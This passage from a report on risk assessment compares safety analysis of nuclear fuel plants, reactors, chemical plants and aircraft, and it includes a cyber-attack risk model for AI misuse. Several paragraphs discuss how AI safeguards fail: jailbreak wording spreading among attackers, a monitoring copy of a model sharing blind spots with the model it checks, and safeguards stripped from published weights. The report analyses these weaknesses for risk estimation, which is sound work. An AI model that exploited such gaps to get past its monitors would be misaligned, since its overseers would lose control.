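1 / (1 + 1/0.003) ≈ 0.003

The two accident sequences then have these frequencies:

- Leak: 0.012 × 0.003 = 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ a year
- Overflow: 0.005 × 0.003 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year

The total is 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, or one criticality accident in about 20,000 years.

In the risk index, the tank and pipes count as one passive safeguard (−3), the dike as another (−3), and the transfer procedure as an administrative safeguard (−1). The duration score is 0.

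- Leak: −3 + (−3) + 0 = −6, or 10⁻⁶ a year
- Overflow: −1 + (−3) + 0 = −4, or 10⁻⁴ a year

| Sequence | PRA, per year | Risk index, per year | Index compared with PRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 36 times too low |
| Overflow | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | About 7 times too high |
| Both | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ | About 2 times too high |

The index ranks the sequences in the wrong order. It rates the overflow as 100 times as likely as the leak, but in the PRA the leak is more than twice as likely as the overflow. The totals are much closer, but only because the two errors partly cancel.

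The factor of 36 is the product of two errors. The index treats six components as one safeguard that leaks once in 1,000 years, but together they leak 12 times as often. It also understates the dike's failure rate by a factor of 3. For the overflow, the index assumes 20 times as many operator errors as the plant has experienced, but the same understatement for the dike partly offsets this, so the overall estimate is about 7 times too high.

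Most of the error therefore comes from giving every safeguard of one type the same score, rather than from adding logarithms. If the engineers had instead rounded the plant's own figures to the nearest power of ten, leaks would have scored −2, overflows −2 and the dike −3. Both sequences would have come to −5, within a factor of four of the PRA's estimates. The NRC's guidance does encourage plants to use their own failure data where they have it.

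These errors could affect a decision. The index puts only the overflow above the guideline of 10⁻⁵ a year, whereas the PRA puts both the overflow and the leak above it. A plant that trusted the index would improve its transfer procedure and expect to remove 99% of the risk. According to the PRA, even a perfect procedure would remove only 29%, and the leak would still happen more than three times as often as the guideline allows.

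However, the PRA result is itself an estimate, based on database figures that the staff call highly uncertain. The example shows that the two methods can disagree by a factor of 36, but because the plant is invented, it doesn't show how often they disagree by that much in real plants.

### A dike that nobody inspected

In 2010 the NRC was considering a new way to grade problems its inspectors find at fuel plants, so the staff also tested how well each method could estimate the seriousness of a fault. They supposed that someone had accidentally left the dike leaking and that the plant then did not inspect it for four years.

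With no working dike, every leak or overflow leads to a criticality accident. The PRA puts the frequency at 0.012 + 0.005 = 0.017 a year. The probability of at least one accident in four years is

1 − e^(−0.017 × 4) ≈ 0.066

With a normally maintained dike, it would have been only about 0.0002, so nearly all of the 0.066 is due to the fault. On the risk index, leaks happen 0.001 times a year and overflows 0.1 times, which gives

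1 − e^(−0.101 × 4) ≈ 0.332

After subtracting the small normal risk, the index gives an increase of 0.332, five times the PRA's figure.

For illustration, the staff suppose that an increase above 0.01 is of "high" significance and one between 0.001 and 0.01 is "moderate". They grade the index result as high and mistakenly grade the PRA result as moderate. The PRA result is 0.066, which is above 0.01, so both results are high by the staff's own thresholds.

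The correction makes the index look better than the staff intended. An inspector using either method would give the fault the same grade, because both results are well above the threshold. The staff also note that order-of-magnitude accuracy is enough for grading inspection findings. A fivefold error would matter only if the true figure were near a boundary. The index is less suitable for deciding whether to fix the pipes or the transfer procedure, because that depends on ranking the two correctly.

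### Assuring safety without estimating risk

The NRC staff concluded that ISA methods were acceptable for assuring safety under Part 70. They also warned against using ISA results to judge a fault's significance without first checking them and correcting them where necessary. An ISA gives a reasonable estimate of risk only in some cases.

These conclusions are compatible because assuring safety and estimating risk require different things. To assure safety, an operator must identify the plant's serious accidents and put adequate safeguards in place. The operator can assume the worst about the weather and ignore some of the safeguards, and if an accident still appears highly unlikely, the true risk is presumably lower. To estimate risk, the operator has to remove these assumptions. An estimate 100 times too high can support the claim that a plant is safe enough, but it would make a minor fault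 look like an emergency.

The argument works only where the assumptions are cautious, and the score for the leaking equipment was not. The staff acknowledge that the index can differ greatly from a more realistic calculation, and report that the NRC has had such cases corrected when it found them. They also put more weight on management measures than on the likelihood scores. A plant that inspects its dike on schedule and repairs it promptly is safer than one that does not, whatever score it gave the dike.

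The favourable verdict was based mostly on the judgement of experienced reviewers, who examined only some of each plant's processes in detail. The staff say that approving a method does not mean endorsing every analysis made with it. Nobody had carried out a plant-wide PRA of a US fuel facility by 2010, so the staff could not compare the two methods across a real plant. One limited study of a particular chemical accident at a plant under construction found that common-cause failures and human errors were the main contributors. The standard risk index has no built-in way to account for common-cause failures and treats human errors crudely.

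The staff suspect that gaps in analysts' knowledge affect the results more than the differences between ISA and PRA do. Engineers who know a fuel process well are usually unfamiliar with formal risk analysis, and PRA specialists need time to learn the plant's many different processes.

### The industry's defence

NEI made its case for ISA in a September 2010 paper, *Integrated Safety Analysis*. It argued mainly that ISA is a design method for making sure that a plant has the right safeguards, and was never a tool for calculating the plant's overall risk. NEI conceded that this makes an ISA hard to use after a safeguard has failed, because the analysis may omit other equipment that would still prevent the accident.

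It also argues that PRA needs data that fuel plants do not have. Reactors have systems similar to one another's, and their operators have pooled records of equipment failures over many years. Fuel plants use varied and often secret processes, so they have no comparable database. The lack of data is a good reason to distrust a precise-looking PRA of a fuel plant, but the index also needs evidence to justify a score of −3 for every passive safeguard. Without data, an analyst using either method relies on judgement.

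NEI's third argument is that fuel plants need less modelling of connections between systems. A reactor has many interdependent systems, some of which share power or cooling water. Most fuel processes can simply stop, and few of their safeguards need electricity. The staff largely agree but mention exceptions, such as fans that keep contaminated air from escaping. If NEI is right, ISA succeeds partly because the plants are simple, and its success would not automatically carry over to AI. A single AI system could help with many attacks, and one change to it could affect all of them.

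The industry also defends the lack of fixed definitions for "unlikely" and "highly unlikely". The NRC chose not to put numbers in the rule because plants differ in how many potential accidents they have and how serious they would be. If a plant has a thousand accident sequences, a per-sequence limit that suits a plant with a dozen may be too loose. Leaving the definitions to each plant allows for this difference, but only if the plant and the NRC account for the number of sequences when they agree on the definitions.

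Cost was another objection to PRA. In *Industry Comments on Staff Draft Comparison Paper on Integrated Safety Analysis*, Schlueter (2010) wrote on NEI's behalf that replacing approved ISAs with PRAs would divert people and money from running plants safely, without a clearly identified safety problem to justify it. She asked the NRC for a thorough comparison of costs and benefits.

### Doubts from the advisory committees

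Members of the NRC's advisory committees had questioned the claim about cost years earlier. *NRC's ACRS/ACNW Joint Subcommittee* (2001) is the transcript of a meeting between members of the NRC's committees on reactor safety and nuclear waste. John Garrick, who with Kaplan had defined risk as a set of triplets, chaired the meeting. He noted that ISA appealed to people partly as a cheaper and simpler method than PRA, but said the difference was "not at all obvious" to him. He asked the staff how much work a complete ISA of a large plant would take, as opposed to its summary.

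Garrick's doubt is reasonable. A good ISA has to find every serious accident, and the staff wrote in 2010 that this part of the work is essentially the same in a PRA. An ISA saves effort later, by using simple scores and leaving out the calculation of total risk, so it saves less when finding the accidents takes up more of the work.

Thomas Kress, the co-chairman, asked why the NRC had chosen three categories instead of five, seven or ten, when accidents have a spectrum of consequences. Thomas Cox of the NRC staff replied that the categories had come out of several years of discussion, and that he could not justify the number in a few minutes. Grouping accidents into three categories does lose information. An accident that kills one worker and an accident that kills twenty both have high consequences, so Part 70 holds them to the same standard of "highly unlikely".

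Both men were asking questions at a meeting meant to gather information, and neither was giving his committee's verdict.

### Proposals to revise Part 70

In 2026 the NRC proposed two sets of changes to Part 70. The first (NRC, 2026), published in May, deals with radioactive by-products and some other nuclear materials. The second, *Modernizing Materials Licensing*, followed in June and would also amend six other parts of the regulations. According to ANS's *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026), the June proposal is part of the agency's response to an executive order on reforming the NRC and would speed up the construction of fuel plants. Publishing these proposals did not change the ISA requirements adopted in 2000.

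In its June announcement, the NRC (2026) also promises a streamlined licensing path for reprocessing plants, which recover usable material from spent reactor fuel. NEI wrote its 2010 defence of ISA with these plants in mind. Reprocessing plants handle large amounts of highly radioactive waste, and even *Integrated Safety Analysis* suggests that a simplified PRA could be a useful addition for accidents that might release it.

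## Safety assessment of reactors, chemical plants and aircraft

Fuel plants rely more heavily on their lists of scenarios than most dangerous industries do. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine deterministic and probabilistic requirements. Deterministic requirements specify events that a system must withstand regardless of their probability, while probabilistic requirements concern how often harm is likely to happen. The combination differs among reactors, chemical plants and aircraft, depending largely on what their engineers know about the system.

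### Accidents chosen in advance

*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the NRC, describes how the first American reactor regulators managed without usable probabilities. In the late 1940s, a committee led by the physicist Edward Teller relied on distance. It wanted an empty zone around each reactor with a radius, in miles, of 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts, which came to five miles for a 250-megawatt reactor. At the Hanford weapons site, the zones extended past the site's borders, so the committee had to look for another basis for safety.

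Reactor designers came to rely on what are now called design-basis accidents. These are events that the designer considers credible and that could lead to a major release of radiation, such as a large break in the cooling system, the ejection of a control rod or the loss of outside electricity. Designers leave out a meteor strike, which is possible but not considered credible. Each design-basis accident is an initiating event, and the designer has to show that the plant would cope with what follows. The analysis uses cautious assumptions, including that one piece of safety equipment fails when it is needed.

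This scenario-level model uses almost no probabilities, apart from the judgement about which events are credible. It gives designers a definite target that a regulator can check. But it doesn't estimate how often several pieces of safety equipment might fail in the same accident. It also encourages people to believe that a plant that can survive the worst event of a given kind will survive the milder ones.

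### The Reactor Safety Study

Early attempts to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster went badly. In 1953, General Electric tried to do it by multiplying the probabilities of the small failures that could lead to one, but within eight months it gave up on producing realistic figures. According to Bartel, its statisticians knew too little about the reactors and its engineers too little about statistics. In the 1960s, a government contractor estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. The lower figure implies that a reactor would run, on average, for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a catastrophe. The government blamed the error largely on the difficulty of estimating the probability of accidents in which one cause produces several failures.

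In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, recruited the engineer Norman Rasmussen to lead a much bigger attempt. The result, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Rasmussen's team had planned to rely mainly on fault trees. These worked well for predicting the failure of a single safety system but poorly for showing how the systems affect one another during an accident, so the team added event trees. The team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. For the 100 reactors expected in the country by 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

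The study's ranking of accidents proved more useful than its estimate of total risk. It found that small pipe breaks contributed more to the risk than large ones, which designers had concentrated on because they seemed the worst way to lose cooling water. After a large break, the pressure in the reactor drops quickly, and pumps that deliver a lot of water at low pressure can cover the core. After a small break, the pressure stays high and the plant needs different pumps that can push water in against it, so a plant that could survive a large break might not survive a small one. The study also drew attention to transients, which are disturbances, such as a loss of outside power, that force a reactor to shut down.

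The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 began with a failed pump and became a small loss of coolant when a relief valve stuck open. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed. The operators misunderstood what was happening and turned off pumps that the core needed, and part of the core melted. The Reactor Safety Study had identified the right category of accident, but Bartel notes that it did not include a sequence in which operators turned off the pumps because they misread a meter. The plant's design also differed from the one Rasmussen's team had analysed.

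### The dispute over the error bounds

By then the NRC had already withdrawn its support for part of the study. After complaints in Congress that the summary gave a misleading impression of certainty, the agency had appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) endorsed event trees and fault trees as methods. The group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but was certain that its error bounds were too narrow.

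The study's summary put the uncertainty in its probabilities at roughly a factor of five either way, so an accident listed as one in a million would have a true probability somewhere between one in 200,000 and one in five million. Lewis and colleagues thought the data was too limited to support so narrow a range, and that the study had handled shared causes of failure badly.

Their clearest example concerns three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. Suppose each rod fails to do so one time in 10,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail with probability (10⁻⁴)³, or 10⁻¹². If instead one rod's failure means that all of them fail in 1% of cases, the probability is 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶. Rasmussen's team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took the square root of their product:

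√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The ordinary average of the same two bounds is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. No evidence about control rods favours one kind of average over the other. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind", and recommended reporting a range when the data cannot support a single number.

They preferred an estimate that NRC staff had based on operating experience. A test at a German reactor of American design had found the whole shutdown system out of order. This was the only such failure in 659 years of reactor operation, a rate of about 0.0015 a year. With monthly tests, a failure would last two weeks on average, or 0.04 years. The chance that the system is out of order when needed is therefore 0.0015 × 0.04, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵, by the same calculation as for the fuel plant's leaking dike. This estimate is four to five times the study's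 figure, although it rests on a single failure.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and warned against using its absolute risk figures uncritically. Some thought the figures were too low, but Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compared the review with two critiques from the power industry's research institute, concluded that the study's average was probably 12 times too high. It also found that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

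Three Mile Island is some evidence against the claim that the study overestimated the rate of core melts by a factor of 12. At the study's rate of one core melt in 20,000 years of operation, the chance of seeing one in 659 years is about 3%. If the true rate were 12 times lower, the chance would be about 0.3%. This was only one accident, at a reactor of a different design, so it doesn't rule out the lower rate.

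The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1995 policy called for wider use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in a way that "complements" the deterministic approach. Reactors must still withstand a fixed list of design-basis accidents, and PRA helps the regulator find combinations of failures that the list leaves out.

### Three levels of reactor PRA

Reactor analysts divide a probabilistic risk assessment into three levels. Level 1 estimates how often an accident would damage the core. Level 2 estimates how often radioactive material would then escape from the containment building, how much would escape and when. Level 3 accounts for the weather, the population and any evacuation to estimate deaths, illness and economic loss outside the plant.

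The figures can differ greatly from one level to the next. The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a core melts once in 20,000 years, but that an accident that soon kills ten or more people happens once in three million years. So only about one core melt in 150 would do that much immediate harm. To derive the second figure from the first, the NRC combined possible releases with weather and population patterns in 140,000 ways.

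A regulator does not need all three levels for every decision. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) gives the US threshold for core damage as 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and an operator can compare a plant with that threshold using Level 1 alone. Stopping there is cautious, because most core-damage accidents would hurt nobody off site. An AI company that sets a threshold for a dangerous capability stops before Level 1.

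### One earthquake at a two-reactor site

Most PRAs cover one reactor at a time, although many sites have several. Interest in accidents that affect a whole site grew after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. That year the NRC's commissioners ordered a Level 3 PRA of an entire site with two reactors, two connected pools of spent fuel and a store of fuel in dry casks. *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) presented the part of the work that considers these sources together.

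Cooper and colleagues first looked for connections between the reactors and the pools: events that would strike the whole site, shared equipment, identical components, and reliance on the same staff. Earthquakes were the only important event that could start an accident at both. After the fuel was damaged, the reactors and pools might also need the same portable pumps, water and operators at the same time. Cooper and colleagues found so few other links that they did not build a formal logic model linking the two.

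The analysts worked through a single scenario, choosing an earthquake of intermediate strength, the sixth of eight classes. They assumed that nobody could save the pools in the strongest earthquakes, while in weaker ones the pools can go many days without intervention. The sixth class leaves about 10 hours to refill the pools and about 22 hours to start spraying water inside the reactors' containment buildings, and both jobs need the same pumps and people on the same day.

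| What the estimate covers | Releases per year | Radiation dose to people within 50 miles (person-rem per year) |
|---|---|---|
| One reactor at power, all hazards | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 27 |
| Spent fuel pools, all hazards | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.52 |
| Both reactors, this class of earthquake | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.94 |
| Both reactors and the pools, this class of earthquake | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.041 |

The last row describes an accident that would happen about once in 32 million years. Such accidents add little to the expected dose, even though each would be worse than one at the reactors alone. The row covers only one class of earthquake and a few ways for the containment to fail, so it is not the total risk of simultaneous accidents. Cooper and colleagues also added the harm from the reactors to the harm from the pools instead of simulating the two releases together. They call the work a proof of concept and did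 not calculate a total for the site, partly because they lacked some of the inputs and partly because they did not expect to learn anything new from it.

The order in which the analysts worked is a good argument for simple models. They first looked for links between the reactors and pools, found few, and so treated them as mostly separate. They then spent their effort on the scenario where a link mattered.

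### Guide words for chemical plants

Chemical engineers often look for scenarios with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the British company ICI developed in the 1960s. A team takes the drawings of a plant and divides them into small sections, such as one pipe or one tank. For each section it states what the designers intended, for example that solvent should flow into a tank at 50 litres a minute until the tank is 80% full. It then combines the features of that intention, such as flow, level and temperature, with a fixed set of guide words:

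| Guide word | Possible departure from the plan |
|---|---|
| No | No solvent flows |
| More | The level rises too high |
| Less | The solvent flows too slowly |
| Reverse | Solvent flows back towards the supply |
| As well as | Water enters with the solvent |
| Part of | One ingredient of a mixture is missing |
| Other than | The pipe delivers a different chemical |

For each departure that makes sense, the team writes down possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards. For "more level", the team might list a failed level controller as a cause, and an overflow and a fire as consequences. The guide words make the team consider dull possibilities that nobody would raise in an open discussion. They work because every pipe has a stated purpose it can depart from. HAZOP finds scenarios but does not estimate how often they happen, and it can easily produce hundreds of them for a large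 plant.

### Layers of protection

For the more serious scenarios, a company can use layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. The analyst takes one cause and one consequence, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. A safeguard counts only if it is an independent protection layer. It must be able to prevent the harm by itself, and it must work regardless of what started the scenario and whether the other layers have failed. The plant must also be able to verify, through tests or records, that the layer is as reliable as the analyst claims.

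Suppose the solvent tank's level controller fails and keeps filling the tank 0.1 times a year. An alarm tells an operator to stop the flow, and this fails one time in 10. A separate automatic valve fails one time in 100. If both safeguards pass the test, the tank overflows

0.1 a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ times a year,

or once in 10,000 years. In the fuel plants' risk index, the same sum would be −1 − 1 − 2 = −4.

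If the controller fails because its level sensor is stuck, and the alarm reads the same sensor, the alarm will stay silent. The analysis then can't count the alarm as protection, and the overflow frequency rises to 10⁻³ per year. If the valve also relies on that sensor, the tank overflows once every ten years on average. The plant has the same three devices in each case, but the risk differs by up to a factor of 1,000.

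An analyst using LOPA deals with dependence by not counting a safeguard that might share a failure with another. This can overstate the risk, since an alarm that shares a sensor with the controller would still help if the controller failed for another reason. If the cautious estimate meets the company's target, the analyst can stop. If it doesn't, or if the layers depend on each other in complicated ways, the company can add a layer or pay for a fault tree that models the shared parts. Only a small fraction of the scenarios from the HAZOP need a fault tree.

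### The billion-hour limit for aircraft

Aircraft makers start from functions instead of equipment. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list what the aircraft has to do, such as slow down on the runway, and ask how each function could go wrong. The brakes might not work, might work on one side only, or might come on during take-off. They call each possibility a failure condition and classify it by its effect on the aircraft, crew and passengers.

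The worst class of failure condition is "catastrophic", which generally means many deaths and the loss of the aircraft. For large passenger aircraft, each catastrophic condition may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The limit for less serious "hazardous" conditions is about once in ten million hours, and for "major" ones about once in 100,000.

Regulators derived the limit of one in a billion flight hours from past accidents. Serious accidents had occurred about once in a million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. To do no worse, a new design could have at most one serious accident from such failures in ten million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, a number they admitted was arbitrary, and allowed each condition a hundredth of that rate, or one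 in a billion hours. Like the NRC's limit for each accident sequence at a fuel plant, this limit is too loose if the true number of conditions is much larger than assumed.

Engineers cannot confirm a limit of one failure per billion flight hours by flying, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need more than 300 years to accumulate a billion hours. They instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of components, often with fault trees. If two independent systems each have a one-in-100,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight, the probability that both fail is 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the limit. But if just 1% of the failures of one system also disable the other, the probability is about 10⁻⁷, or 100 times the limit.

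Aviation rules require that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Engineers also search for shared causes of failure, such as fragments from a burst engine that could cut two hydraulic lines running side by side. The assessment depends on classifying failure conditions correctly and keeping the classifications current, which did not happen with the Boeing 737 MAX.

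Software gets different treatment, because a program does not wear out like a pump and has no comparable failure rate. The more serious the consequences of an error, the more thoroughly developers must specify, review and test the program. For the most critical software, they must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. These checks give confidence in the software without estimating its probability of failure. They would be hard to apply to an advanced AI model, because its behaviour comes from training and, as Touzet and colleagues observe, its developers have no complete blueprint of its internal logic.

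### Conditions for a simple model

| Condition | Reactors | Chemical plants | Aircraft | Does an advanced AI system meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded system | Most radioactive material is in the core and fuel stores | Drawings show the vessels and pipes | Engineers can list the functions | Mostly no |
| Failure data | Operators pool decades of records | Common equipment has typical failure rates | Components have long service records | Partly |
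| Separable safeguards | Analysts check for shared power, water and staff | A layer must be independent to count | No single failure may cause a catastrophe | Partly |
| Controlled changes | Significant changes need a safety review | Staff review changes before making them | Design changes need approval | Partly, but not once the model is public |
| Conservative assumptions | The designer assumes that safety equipment fails | The analyst gives no credit for doubtful layers | Engineers classify failures by their severe effects | Sometimes |

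**Bounded system.** A company knows which computers run its AI system, but it cannot diagram everything users might do with it. The same model can write a school essay or help with a network attack, and somebody can connect it to a new tool at any time. A HAZOP team would have no list of intended flows to work from. A system that only sorts invoices and cannot reach the internet comes much closer to being bounded.

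AI companies can test some safeguards far more often than a chemical plant can test a valve. If a filter stops 9,900 of 10,000 harmful requests, its failure rate in the test is 1%. That rate may not hold in use, because once an attacker finds wording that gets past the filter, others can copy it, and the filter may then fail almost every time. Valve failures don't help anyone make other valves fail. Records of actual harm are also much scarcer than test results.

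Suppose a company trains its model to refuse harmful requests and uses a second copy of the model to monitor the answers. A prompt that gets past the first copy may well get past the second, so under the independence test in layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the analyst should not multiply their failure rates. Checking a customer's identity before granting access is more plausibly a separate layer, because it does not depend on how the model processes a prompt.

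**Controlled changes.** A company that runs its own model can freeze a version, test it and decide when to replace it. But a new round of training can alter many behaviours at once, whereas a new pump affects a known part of a plant. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with a copy can modify the model and remove its safeguards. Risk assessment is still possible for systems that change often. The IAEA's *Procedures for conducting probabilistic safety assessment for non-reactor nuclear facilities* (2002) notes that fuel facilities change their equipment and processes more often than reactors do, and still recommends a simplified probabilistic risk assessment for many of them. But it ties the depth of the analysis to the facility's hazard and complexity, and by that standard the most capable AI systems need the deepest analysis.

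**Conservative assumptions.** A chemical engineer can assume that a tank loses all its contents, and the size of the tank limits the harm. An AI assessor can similarly assume that every safeguard fails and every attacker gets the system's full help. The risk may still be acceptable if the system is weak, but the same assumption may make any release of a very capable system look intolerable, and the assessor then has to estimate how well the safeguards work. Reactor designers also learned from small pipe breaks that preparing for the worst case does not necessarily cover the others. In AI, safeguards designed to stop one expert group from building a weapon might do nothing to prevent thousands of ordinary frauds.

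## Scenario models built for AI risks

Despite these difficulties, several groups have built scenario models for AI, mostly for cyber attacks and biological weapons. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published a six-step method for building them, based on their formula of initiating events, probability and harm. The steps are to choose scenarios, break them into parts, estimate the risk without AI, pick test results that bear on the parts, estimate how AI changes each part, and combine the estimates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyber attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

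### Choosing the attacks

Murray and colleagues define a scenario by its actor, target and vector (the kind of attack). For actors, they borrow a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. For targets, they group the sectors that the American and British governments list as critical infrastructure. In their example, these categories allow 560 combinations, of which they kept nine after several rounds of discussion with four cybersecurity experts.

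The researchers removed near duplicates and unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They favoured attacks that have often happened before, and kept only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Because of this last rule, finding that AI raises the risk in most of the nine models would be weak evidence about cyber attacks in general.

### Breaking an attack into factors

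In the second step, Murray and colleagues split the initiating events into actors and attempts, and the probability into steps:

harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × damage per successful attack

Each *p* is conditional on the steps before it, as in an event tree. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving between machines. The researchers decided against drawing a detailed tree of attacks on one typical network because no single network represents a whole class of targets, and data about particular networks is scarce.

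The model assumes that every step either succeeds or fails, and that one failure ends the attack. Completing the third step therefore implies completing the first two, so an expert estimating the fourth only needs to assume that the third succeeded. If attackers have several ways to complete a step, the model combines those the researchers listed and assigns any others a probability of zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they have not listed every path, so this simplification makes attacks look less likely to succeed than they are.

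The third step is to estimate the baseline risk from incident reports, police and government figures, and security companies' data. Much of this data covers the two or three years before the study, and the researchers assume that AI gave attackers no real help in that period. As evidence, they note that in May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks on Cybench, one of the benchmarks they use. If AI was already helping some attackers by then, the baseline is too high and the models understate the uplift.

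### From a test score to a probability

A key risk indicator connects the risk model to something evaluators can measure. Murray and colleagues looked at two dozen cyber benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or had another AI system mark the answers. They kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, with difficulty measured by the time the fastest human team needed. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

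For each benchmark, the researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty. They then asked experts about each task: if this is the hardest task that an AI system can solve more than nine times in ten, how likely is a criminal group with full access to the system to complete this step? The answers give five points on a curve from test score to probability, and the researchers can read off values between them. They use the same method to estimate the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage.

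Nine human experts answered these questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert had to make 50 estimates. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model simulate five different cybersecurity experts.

Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which is deceiving people into giving up money or access. For phishing, the researchers therefore had to assume that skill at breaking software is some indication of skill at writing convincing emails. The questions are also based on the assumption that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI system, so the answers describe the risk without safeguards. A company that blocks most malicious requests would need to estimate separately how much that reduces the risk.

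### Combining the estimates

For each factor, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The researchers fit a probability distribution to these answers. The sixth step is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws one value for every factor and multiplies the values together. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are about the average annual harm, not how much the harm would vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, enormous losses.

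The average can differ from the best guess. For quantities such as attempts per year, the researchers use a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

If the best guess is 5 attempts and the limits are 2 and 20, the average is 7. Multiplying the experts' best guesses would therefore underestimate the risk whenever they think a factor could be much higher than their guess but not much lower.

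In each round, the computer takes all its values from the same expert. If one expert gives each of two steps a 20% chance and another gives each an 80% chance, their estimates that both steps happen are 4% and 64%, which average 34%. Picking an expert at random for each step would give 50% × 50%, or 25%, because it would ignore that an expert who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the next.

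### An example with two changes

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 5 attempts a year. An attack has three steps, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, so 10% of attempts succeed. Each success does $200,000 of damage. The baseline risk is

100 × 5 × 0.1 × $200,000 = $10 million a year

An AI system then lets each group make 8 attempts a year and raises the first step from 0.4 to 0.6. The product of the steps becomes 0.15, and the risk is

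100 × 8 × 0.15 × $200,000 = $24 million a year

| What AI changes | Successful attacks per year | Harm per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | $10 million | |
| Attempts only | 80 | $16 million | $6 million |
| First step only | 75 | $15 million | $5 million |
| Both | 120 | $24 million | $14 million |

The increases from each change alone add up to $11 million, but the two changes together add $14 million. The other $3 million arises because the 300 extra attempts also have the higher success rate.

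Murray and colleagues divide the increase between the two changes using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the changes could happen. The rise in attempts adds $6 million if it comes first and $9 million if it comes second, an average of $7.5 million. The better first step adds $5 million or $8 million, an average of $6.5 million. Attempts therefore account for 54% of the increase. Their own calculation uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, so the order doesn't matter. Attempts rose by a factor of 1.6 and the total by a factor of 2.4, so the share due to attempts is log 1.6 / log 2.4, which is also 54%.

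The cheapest way to reduce risk may be to change a step that AI did not affect, so a company choosing a safeguard should not simply pick the factor that contributed most to the increase in risk. Undoing the rise in attempts would save $9 million a year, and undoing the change to the first step would save $8 million. A safeguard that halved the success rate of the second step, which AI did not affect, would save $12 million.

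### Results for nine kinds of attack

The nine scenarios are phishing by amateurs, data theft, the sale of stolen access, attacks that knock services offline, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites, and espionage by states. Murray and colleagues ran each model at three levels: the baseline, the best AI systems of October 2025, and a hypothetical system that can solve even the hardest tasks they used. The best systems at the time solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

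With the 2025 systems, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still with the hypothetical system. Phishing by amateurs had the largest increase with the 2025 systems, which the simulated experts attributed to AI already being able to write personalised emails and gather information about victims. This explanation is plausible, but neither benchmark measures those skills, so the evidence for this increase is some of the weakest in the study.

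Expected harm fell below the baseline in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues add that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. In the earlier example of 5 attempts a year, replacing the limits of 2 and 20 with 3 and 7 lowers the average from 7 to 5, even though the best guess stays the same. Small drops also compound, so if four factors each fall by 10%, the total falls by about a third. The two decreases are therefore poor evidence that AI made large companies or governments safer. The same effect may have hidden part of the increase in the other scenarios.

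The number of actors, the chance of success and the damage each contributed a lot to the uplift in some scenarios and little in others, and sometimes one fell while another rose. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts thought that more attempts would attract the police and that attackers would run short of infrastructure. Among the steps of an attack, AI helped most with getting into the network, running malicious code and doing the final damage, but this also varied widely. If these results are right, a safeguard that limits one factor will do much more against some attacks than others.

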